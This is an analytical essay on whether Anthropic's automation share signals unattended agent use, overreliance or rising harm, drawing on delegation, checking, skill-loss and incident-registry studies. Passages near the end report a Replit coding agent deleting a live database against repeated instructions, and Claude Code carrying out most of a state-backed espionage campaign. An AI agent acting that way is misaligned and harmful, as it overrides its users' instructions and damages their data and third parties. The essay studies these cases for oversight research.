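A defender of the label could accept all of this for chat but argue that a directive request on the API is quite a good sign of unattended action. Someone who asks for a letter on Claude.ai has to read it, or at least copy it, before it has any effect. On the API, a company's software can send the request and pass the reply straight to a customer or a database, and there may be nobody present to review it.

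Anthropic has made part of this argument when discussing jobs. In the March 2026 edition of the Index, it wrote that directive use is much more common on the API, where there is "less need for a human in the loop". Its examples included automated customer support for payment and billing problems. Office and administrative work also grew by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API records, which Anthropic took as a sign that businesses were automating routine tasks such as managing email and scheduling appointments.

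The February study gives this argument some support. No person was apparent in about 27% of API tool calls, and the true share without direct oversight may be higher because Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

The unattended share is still much smaller than the automation share would suggest. About three-quarters of API records counted as automation in November 2025. If all of those had been unattended, human involvement would have been apparent in only about a quarter of tool calls, but Anthropic found it in up to 73%. The comparison is rough because the study of agents covers only requests in which Claude used a tool, while the Index also covers requests for text. But Claude would have had to overestimate human involvement enormously to explain the difference.

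Neither dataset also measures how often plain text from Claude triggers an action elsewhere, which is the kind of case the defence of the label is about. In the refund example, Claude returns a yes or no and uses no tools, so a sample of tool calls would exclude it even though the retailer's software pays out on the answer. The Index would include the request but no information about the payment. In January 2026, Anthropic said it could find out in future work which tasks customers were building into their production workflows.

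Some API traffic has a person nearby. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample, and even experienced users left at least some approvals on in more than half of their interactive sessions. A request to draft a sales email may come from a program that sends it immediately or from one that saves it in a salesperson's drafts folder, and the API record could be identical in both cases.

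The evidence supports a limited version of the defence. A directive request on the API is probably more likely than one in chat to lead to an action that nobody reviews, but Anthropic has not published figures on how much more likely. It could test how well the directive label tracks unattended API work by applying the collaboration labels and the human-involvement ratings to the same API records. If people were absent from 60% of directive requests and 20% of the others, the label would be a useful but imperfect proxy. If the two rates were similar, a rise in directive requests would be almost no evidence of a change in supervision.

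## Does more delegation mean earned trust or overreliance?

The automation share could rise from earned trust, because AI systems have become more reliable, or from overreliance, because people have stopped noticing mistakes. The case for earned trust is strongest in software and AI research, where agents succeed more often than they used to and tests expose many errors. For most other users, nobody has published figures that show in the same data how much people delegate, how often the AI succeeds and how much people check its work. Studies of checking and skill loss give some reason for concern.

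### Calibrated trust

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which means neglecting it when it would help. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See explained both through trust, which is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People tend to misuse a system when their trust exceeds its abilities and disuse it when their trust falls short of them.

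Lee and See also asked how precisely trust reflects differences in reliability. Suppose Claude writes good letters to suppliers but often gets tax rules wrong. The shop owner's trust is well calibrated if she skims the letters and checks the tax answers carefully. If she skims both, her average level of trust may be about right, but she still overrelies on Claude for tax.

Some growth in delegation may correct for too little trust. In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic inferred from the steady growth in Claude Code's longest runs that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But an agent's ability to finish a job alone doesn't show that its mistakes would do little harm.

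### The same rise in four situations

The table shows a hypothetical office that brings 100 tasks to an AI system. The office delegates 40 of them in the first column and 50 in every other column. Each check costs £3 of someone's time and always catches any mistake.

| | Before | Earned trust | Overreliance | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Done correctly | 80% | 92% | 80% | 92% |
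| Results checked | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistakes that get through | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Cost of each mistake | £20 | £20 | £20 | £100 |
| **Total cost of mistakes** | **£80** | **£40** | **£160** | **£200** |

The delegation share rises by ten points in every case, while the cost of mistakes halves, doubles or more than doubles. Success rates distinguish earned trust from overreliance here, but not from the case in the last column, where the AI is just as reliable but the office has started giving it more important work.

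Checking less can be reasonable. A check is worth making when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the check. Before the change, that product is 20% of £20, or £4, so a £3 check is worth making. Under earned trust it drops to £1.60, and the office could reasonably stop checking. In the last column it is £8, so skipping a check loses more money on average than it saves.

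This rule also assumes that the person who decides whether to check is the one harmed by a mistake. If an agent sends wrong bills to a firm's customers, much of the harm falls on the customers. The firm could then check enough for its own interests but too little for everyone else's.

### Are delegated tasks succeeding more often?

Among OpenAI's own researchers, reliance on agents rose together with the agents' reliability, as calibrated trust would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, describes researchers giving agents more complex tasks and getting better results.

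Delegated tasks still need supervision. A researcher who leaves a two-to-four-hour task unsupervised will get a finished job less than half the time. Longer tasks need more help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one intervention. Those interventions are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that researchers were paying attention.

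Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex inference coding (writing code to run finished models). A well-calibrated researcher would trust agents much more with the first kind of work than the second. A change in the mix of tasks could also raise the average success rate without any improvement in the agents. If 20 of every 100 delegated tasks moved from inference coding to training-run checks, overall success would rise by about 11 points.

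Researchers becoming more patient could have a similar effect. Someone who used to step in after ten minutes and now waits an hour gives the agent more chances to recover from its mistakes, so more tasks end without help. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a doubling in seven months, but both could contribute.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers at Anthropic who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the adopters' code output grew substantially and that staff deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people.

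A low reversal rate is a much better sign of earned trust than a high automation share, because it reflects the quality of the work after the handover. But poor checking would also keep the rate low, because staff can reverse only the mistakes they find. Engineers also chose when to adopt agents, as the researchers acknowledge, and those who expected good results may have adopted them first. According to the summary, engineers were making about five times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025, so at a constant rate of bad changes, the number of bad changes would also grow about fivefold.

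### Success as Claude judges it

For ordinary users, the main evidence on success is Claude's own rating of each transcript. In November 2025, Claude rated 67% of chat transcripts and 49% of API transcripts as successful, which suggests that it succeeds less often where people delegate more.

A firm can sensibly delegate work that an AI gets wrong half the time if it can easily detect the failures. Suppose one firm uses a program that tests each answer and tries up to three times. If each attempt has a 49% chance of success regardless of the others, the program gets a working answer about 87% of the time. A second firm that skips the test will use a bad answer about half the time. Only the second firm is overrelying on the AI, although the success rate per attempt is the same for both.

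Success rates fall faster with task length on the API than in chat. In the January 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic found that API success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours on the API, but in chat it would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that conversation in effect breaks a long job into smaller steps.

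These success rates can't be compared with OpenAI's. In November 2025, Claude succeeded about half the time on 3.5-hour tasks in API use, while four months later OpenAI's agents succeeded 23% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. The gap probably comes from different tasks and different definitions of success rather than from OpenAI's agents being that much worse.

The same edition contains a hint that people don't finely adjust how much they delegate. Success in chat fell from 70% for prompts below high-school level to 66% for college-level ones, but the automation share was about the same at every education level. But Claude also saves more time on complex work. Anthropic estimated that it made people about nine times as fast on high-school-level tasks and 12 times as fast on college-level ones. Delegating harder work can therefore be reasonable even though it fails more often, provided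 somebody notices the failures.

People also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate will overstate what Claude can do in general. If a better model encourages them to attempt more difficult tasks, the success rate may stay flat even as Claude becomes more reliable. A rising automation share with a flat success rate would therefore be weak evidence of overreliance unless the tasks were equally hard.

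The larger problem is that Claude grades its own work, and Anthropic claims only that the grades are directionally accurate. A lenient grader would distort both the success rates and the gap between chat and the API. Suppose Claude passes 95% of true successes but also 30% of failures. Correcting for these errors would lower the published success rate from 67% to about 57% for chat and from 49% to about 29% for the API, widening the gap from 18 points to about 28.

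### What experienced users do differently

In the February 2026 sample, experienced users delegated less than newer users and succeeded more often, by about five percentage points according to Anthropic. Because experienced users bring different work, Anthropic also compared people within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, which reduced the gap to about three points. Adding controls for the model, the type of use and the country raised it to about four.

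One explanation is that newcomers delegate too much, get some poor results and learn which tasks they need to discuss with the AI. If so, the newcomers are overrelying, and a fall in the automation share could be a sign of healthier use.

But early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and the lead could also arise solely because unsuccessful users quit. Suppose that of 100 new users, 50 succeed in 60% of their conversations and 50 in 72%, for an average of 66%. If 40 of the less successful users quit within six months, the remaining 60 users average 70%, which is a four-point lead even though nobody has learned anything.

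Iteration may also account for some of experienced users' lead. Their directive share is about nine points lower than newcomers'. If back-and-forth raised the chance of success by 18 points, the whole gap between chat and the API, that difference would add about 1.6 points to their success rate. Comparing only directive conversations would be more informative. If experienced users still did better, they would probably be choosing more suitable tasks to delegate or giving better instructions.

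Knowing a subject seems to encourage people to delegate. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the field. Their sessions also succeeded more often, though intermediate users did nearly as well as experts. People who can recognise a bad result have more reason to delegate, so this pattern fits calibrated trust well.

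Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can pull together a research overview in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. Many users may lack that expertise. Claude estimated that people could have completed 96% of requests about managing their personal lives by themselves, but only 82% of software requests. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, so users can check some of the remaining 18% of software requests, but mistakes in those requests are still the most likely to go unnoticed.

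### Do people check the results?

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from January 2026 for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or questioning Claude's reasoning. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, people gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

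People may check a product less carefully when it looks finished, which would be a sign of overreliance. But they can also test an app by opening it, which a transcript would not record. The researchers found that people were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined its work over several rounds. Part of that difference arises because someone who sends only one message cannot question the reply. With this method, directive conversations will nearly always look unchecked, even if the person checks the work afterward.

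Inside Anthropic, agents write too much for staff to check all of it. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long staff would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department. The last column is based on a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a working week |
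|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week could get through only about 40% of the agent's output. Leaving the rest unread is not in itself negligent, because much of what an agent writes is probably intermediate work, and running a test can reveal more than reading every line. The figures for finance and legal work are more worrying, because an error in a contract or a set of accounts doesn't cause a visible failure like a program crash.

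Other results from the study suggest that people are still involved. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Managing agents, which the researchers call "meta-work", grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. It includes building monitors and checking output.

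Both numbers need careful interpretation. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that the waiting time includes agents left idle after someone has gone home for the night. Meta-work also includes writing standing instructions, which may reduce supervision later. People can also give their attention to the wrong requests. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who report a closed juice box and a bleeding finger with equal alarm. Someone who answers many trivial requests may have little patience left for a serious one.

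How much checking a task needs depends on its stakes, which outside researchers have begun to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic described three studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that more than half of the actionable conversations in the Stanford study involved consequential or high-stakes tasks, and that human-led collaboration was still the dominant pattern. People usually seem to stay in charge in chat, but it would be more useful to know how often they hand over high-stakes tasks completely.

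### Skills and self-assessment

Even well-judged delegation could become overreliance if people lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Neely traces this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that as automation improves, operators get less practice for when they have to take over.

Heavy delegators don't report such a loss. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of users, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. The share reporting more learning was about the same at every level of automation, while the share reporting more valuable skills rose with automation. Heavier delegators were optimistic about the meaning of their work and their autonomy in it, as well as about pay and job security.

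Optimism is poor evidence of earned trust, since people who trust Claude too much would also be optimistic. The survey's findings on views of AI's capability have the same problem. Heavier delegators thought AI could do more of their work alone. Anthropic suggested that they may have learned this by handing over whole tasks and seeing the results, or that they may have delegated because they already believed it. Their trust would be calibrated only if the first explanation is right. Controlling for how long people had used Claude barely changed the link between delegation and optimism, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm.

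Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer the survey. People who stopped using Claude because relying on it had hurt them would not appear in it. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

People can also be badly wrong about their own performance with AI. In a METR trial from July 2025, which *Colleague or contractor* summarises, 16 experienced developers thought AI tools made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The tools were far weaker than today's and the group was small, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The 39-point error is still a reason not to rely on a survey to tell earned trust from overreliance.

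An experiment suggests the opposite of the survey. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

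Participants who left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more. These groups resemble the Index's directive and learning conversations. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect weaker programmers delegating more. The trial also lasted only about an hour and involved a new skill, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have.

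A study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, gives some evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study did not randomise the change, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. The AI system was also an image detector rather than an agent. But the doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell when they worked without AI, as an overseer would also need to do.

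In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some shared the fear of losing the technical competence they needed to supervise Claude. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, which suggests they relied on Claude fairly cautiously at the time. By August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were logging 19 hours for every hour an employee worked.

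### When people defer to the AI's judgement

Overreliance can also affect what people believe and decide. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for these effects in 1.5 million Claude conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports signs of "reality distortion", in which the AI compromises a person's judgement about what is true, in one conversation in 1,300. Signs of "action distortion", which concerns what the person does, appeared in one in 6,000. According to The Biggish, one in 2,500 showed reliance on AI for daily tasks, which the researchers treat as a factor that amplifies the risk.

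The automation share could not detect problems this rare. Action distortion would appear in about 170 of a million conversations, while a one-point change in the share involves 10,000. Overreliance could also raise the augmentation share. If someone asks Claude a series of questions about whether to leave a partner and then does what it recommends, the conversation would probably be labeled as learning, which counts as augmentation.

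The Biggish also reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, but suggested that the user base or the way people use Claude may have changed. They judged potential for harm from transcripts, which seldom show whether a person later regretted a decision. The increase is consistent with growing overreliance, but like a rise in the automation share, it could also come from a new mix of users without anyone becoming less careful.

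### Results that would favour each reading

Better evidence would come from following the same people over time and having someone other than the model grade the work. The table shows what to expect under earned trust and under overreliance if those people delegate more.

| What to measure | Earned trust | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Success on equally hard delegated tasks | Rises, especially for the kinds of task people delegate more | Stays flat or falls |
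| Checking | Falls mainly where mistakes are cheap or easy to reverse | Falls just as much where mistakes are costly |
| Response to a failure | People delegate less of that kind of work for a while | People carry on as before |
| Work without the AI | People can still find mistakes | People miss more mistakes than they used to |

The most direct test of overreliance would be to plant mistakes in agents' drafts and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. An employer could withdraw the faulty drafts before they had any effect.

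Suppose staff review 100 drafts from an AI agent, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a planted mistake. At first they accept 64 of the sound drafts and six of the faulty ones. A year later they accept 76 of the sound drafts. If they now accept five of the faulty ones, they trust the agent more but still catch most of its mistakes. If they accept 15, they have mostly stopped checking. The firm's automation share could rise by the same amount in both cases.

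## Does the share rise before harm does?

No published evidence shows that the automation share rises before agents do more harm. Anthropic has released too few samples to establish a pattern, public records of agent incidents are too uneven to show a trend, and the most dangerous uses are too rare to affect the share noticeably. The split between automation and augmentation has been useful in research on young people's jobs, but that research compares occupations and doesn't forecast anything.

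### What an early warning has to do

Economists have long tested indicators against recessions. In 1967 Geoffrey Moore and Julius Shiskin published a system for scoring US indicators on criteria including timing, fit with past business cycles and economic significance. The automation share would pass equivalent tests if it consistently rose before harm did, gave few false alarms and had a stable causal link to harm.

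Consistent timing means the share leads harm by a similar interval each time. If it led by two months once and two years the next, a safety team wouldn't know when to expect harm. Even respected indicators also produce false alarms. The US yield curve, which is used to predict recessions, inverted in 2022, meaning that short-term interest rates rose above long-term ones, but no recession came in the next two years.

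The causal link matters because a past correlation may not continue. Building permits rise before construction does because builders need a permit before they start, but an agent can delete a database without any earlier rise in directive requests to Claude.

The outcome to predict would be the monthly number of incidents in which a deployed agent did damage. Each incident would need a date, an estimate of its severity and a note of whether anyone reviewed the action first. Analysts would also need to know how much work agents did that month, because incidents could increase with more use even if agents had not become more dangerous.

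Official reporting is unlikely to supply such a series soon. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, but the authorities that receive the reports have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, require reports only from a handful of frontier developers, and only of catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control.

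### The best record of agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant public record. Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records dating from 2022 to early September 2026. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible, and cases where an agent acted from cases where a person acted on its advice.

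A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those involved real harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that researchers disclosed | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The 34 harmful failures without an attacker are closest to what people fear from careless delegation, but they are too few to show a trend. A 50% increase from one year to the next would clearly exceed chance only if the registry had about 40 such cases in the first year and 60 in the second.

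Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates or trends, because the counts depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplied the largest group of records. Leaving it out raises the proportion of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

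Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak support for the delegation argument because the two groups contain different kinds of records, so we can learn little from comparing them about whether autonomy makes harm more likely. Most of the records about assistants are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which seldom involve real harm, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents are attacks or accidents. Among failures with no attacker, all four involving assistants did real harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous agents.

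### Why incident counts can mislead

Broader databases have more entries but similar problems. The AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The OECD's monitor, which sorts news stories automatically, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The researchers argue that any such count combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how often people report the harm.

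An incident enters a public database only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records the incident and reports it, and the database's maintainers then find and accept the report. If 70% of the incidents reaching each of these six stages passed it, about 12% of all incidents would enter the database. If the pass rate at every stage rose to 80%, about 26% would, so the count would more than double with no change in harm.

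Whether a study counts database entries or instances of harm can matter even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few described large groups of users.

Public attention makes the automation share harder to test as an indicator of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that people report more incidents when interest in AI rises, which creates a spurious correlation between incident counts and growth in use. A popular new agent could raise both the share and the incident count even if it were safer than the product it replaced. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably the larger bias overall, as incidents become too routine to attract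 coverage.

Reports also come disproportionately from certain places and people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected accounts of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, says its cases probably favour dramatic events and technically literate users, partly because developers inside companies often can't share transcripts. A constant bias would distort the reported level of harm more than its trend, but interest in agents has changed over time, which could distort the trend too.

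### The share beside the record

The next table sets the published shares beside some prominent incidents. A dash marks a period with no published share or no incident chosen.

| Date | Automation share on Claude.ai | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% | – |
| July 2025 | – | A coding agent on Replit, a software-building platform, reportedly deletes a live database |
| August 2025 | 49% | – |
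| September 2025 | – | Anthropic detects an espionage campaign that uses Claude Code |
| November 2025 | 45% | Anthropic discloses the campaign |
| February 2026 | 44% | – |
| 2026, to early September | – | An attacker publishes unauthorised software with an exposed credential; a research demonstration runs code on 16 people's computers without their consent |

The espionage case is the most serious of these. Anthropic, which describes identifying and disrupting the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion work against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

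Whether this case seems to support the share as an indicator depends on whether the attack is dated by its disclosure or its detection. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in the same week that it took the November sample, which showed a fall in automation, so the share seems to have moved the wrong way. But Anthropic had detected the attack in mid-September, shortly after the August peak, which makes the share look like a successful warning. Whole databases have the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) explains that they typically record incidents by report date, which can be days to months after the event.

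Neither reading is convincing. The attackers used Claude Code, while the share in the table comes from chats on Claude.ai, and Anthropic had left conversations flagged for possible safety violations out of the August sample. A state-sponsored group's decision to automate its hacking also has no obvious connection with how ordinary users ask Claude to write letters. Even on the favourable reading, the warning would have come too late to be useful, because Anthropic published the August figures on 15 September, at about the time it found the attack.

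The Replit case also fits the argument poorly. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes before it deleted the database. A conversation with so many instructions could plausibly count as task iteration, which is part of the augmentation share.

The four shares in the table give only three changes, a rise and two falls, and the last fall is small enough that classifier drift could explain it. If harm from agents grew throughout the period, which is likely because agents spread rapidly, it grew after the rise and both falls. Evidence that the share leads harm would require harm to grow faster after the share rises and more slowly after it falls, over several cycles.

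The same shortage of data means that no one can rule out that the share rises before harm does. Overreliance might take a year to cause visible damage, so the effects of the August 2025 peak might not appear until August 2026 or later. But an analyst free to choose any delay between the share and the harm could find a match in almost any record of incidents.

### Rare sessions and rising volume

A small part of AI use could cause most of the severe harm, and growth in that part might barely change the automation share, however often it is sampled. Suppose high-stakes sessions in which Claude acts unattended double from 0.1% to 0.2% of all use. The automation share rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. It rises by that much only if every additional session counts as automation and replaces one that counted as augmentation. If the new sessions replace other automated ones, the share doesn't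 change. Changing the labelling model moved the August 2025 share by four points, 40 times as much.

In a sample of a million conversations, the number of these sessions would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Anyone who could reliably identify and count them would notice the increase immediately. It would barely change the automation share, which also includes about 450,000 requests for recipes, letters and scripts.

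The effect on expected harm could be very large. Suppose the 450,000 ordinary delegated conversations cause an average of 1p of damage each, and the 1,000 high-stakes sessions cause £100 each.

| Change | Effect on the automation share | Total expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | £104,500 |
| Ordinary delegation rises by 100,000 conversations | Up 10 points | £105,500 |
| High-stakes sessions double | Up 0.1 points at most | About £204,500 |

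The change that nearly doubles the damage is too small to see in the share, while the change that would alarm a reader of the Index increases the damage by about 1%.

A share also doesn't measure volume. Automation's share on Claude.ai fell from 49% to 44% between August 2025 and February 2026, but if total use grew by more than about 11% over those months, people delegated more tasks in February than in August. If use doubled, they delegated about 80% more. The growth of Codex in early 2026 shows how quickly the volume of delegated work can change.

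In their framework, Mengesha and colleagues classify a risk as "escalating" if harm per use is rising while use is steady or growing, and as "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. The automation share measures neither the amount of use nor the harm per use, so it can't be used to place a risk in either category.

### The split and young workers' jobs

The split between automation and augmentation has come closest to passing an outside test in labour economics. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses it to study US employment in records from the payroll company ADP. The paper's main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

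The latest version, from August 2026, finds no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

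That headline result uses an estimate of which tasks language models could help with, not the Economic Index. The researchers then used the Index to ask whether the kind of AI use mattered. They gave each occupation separate scores for automation, augmentation and overall use of Claude, and estimated how each score related to employment, considering all three together. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

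| Age | Automation, March 2025 data | Augmentation, March 2025 data | Automation, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −8.4 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | −4.1 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

Among the youngest workers, only automation is clearly related to employment, and this relationship is weaker for older workers. Augmentation is associated with modest employment gains for workers over 40. The automation results are similar in the later data, although those data come from several editions of the Index and include API traffic. This suggests that the labels reflect real differences between occupations, even if changes to the classifier make the overall share hard to compare over time.

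#### What the critics dispute

The main dispute is about timing. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that AI arrived too late to have caused the decline. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) similarly found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and stabilised after the release.

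Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or layoffs would leave no 22-year-olds, and the 25-year-olds would turn 26. The group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, while workers moving up from younger ages would keep the older groups level.

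In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In the August revision, adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result, and the gap had kept widening long after rates peaked. Government data support part of their case. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

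Other checks are less favourable. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 points to nine. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

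Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they do not know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

### Why the result does not carry over to agents

Even for jobs, the study does not show that the automation share rises before employment changes. The employment changes start in November 2022, and Anthropic took its first sample 25 months later, when more than half of the study period had passed. Causation could also run the other way, if firms with fewer junior staff give more of the junior work to Claude. A study testing whether the share predicts employment would rank occupations using the March 2025 data and then look only at employment after that date.

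The overall automation share would have been a poor guide to the timing of harm. By the researchers' measure, the gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but the automation share on Claude.ai fell between August 2025 and February 2026. The useful information was in the differences between occupations.

The causal link is also more direct for jobs than for agentic risk. If junior employees mainly prepare first drafts, and a manager can get a usable draft from one request, the firm may hire fewer juniors. A directive conversation is fairly good evidence of that possibility, but weaker evidence of agentic risk, since a draft does no damage by itself.

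Employment is also much easier to measure than harm. Payroll records count nearly everyone a firm employs, including people in occupations where nothing newsworthy happens. To repeat the study for agents, researchers would need a rate of harm for each occupation. The Agent Incident Registry lists 34 harmful accidents involving generative agents, or about one for every 18 of the more than 600 occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

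Finally, an effect on jobs builds up across many ordinary tasks, and the share counts those tasks. But a single session can cause a severe agent incident, even in an occupation where people rarely delegate anything.

### A better case for diffuse harm

The case for the share as an early indicator is strongest for small, ordinary mistakes, such as wrong figures in invoices or outdated advice in customer emails. These come from common uses of AI, so the tail problem largely disappears. When people hand over more whole tasks, they probably see less of the work in progress and have fewer chances to notice an error.

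Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 5% of conversations, and that people catch a fifth of the mistakes when they hand over the whole task and three-fifths when they work alongside Claude. With an automation share of 45%, about 29,000 mistakes per million conversations would go unnoticed. At 55%, the number would rise to 31,000. Cutting Claude's error rate from 5% to 4.5% would more than cancel this modest increase.

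The effect could be larger, and the share could rise before harm does, if people become worse at reviewing delegated work. If people who had delegated heavily for a year caught only a tenth of the mistakes in that work, the total would rise to about 34,000. The extra mistakes would follow the increase in delegation, as people lost practice or stopped expecting to find anything wrong. This is plausible because Polish endoscopists' detection rates fell after they began working with AI, but nobody has measured it for users of AI agents.

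Incident databases would be a poor way to test whether the share rises before harm does. Mengesha and colleagues list slow, subtle and diffuse harms among those least likely to enter a public database. A warning of such harms would be especially valuable because few other signals exist, but its accuracy would also be especially hard to check.

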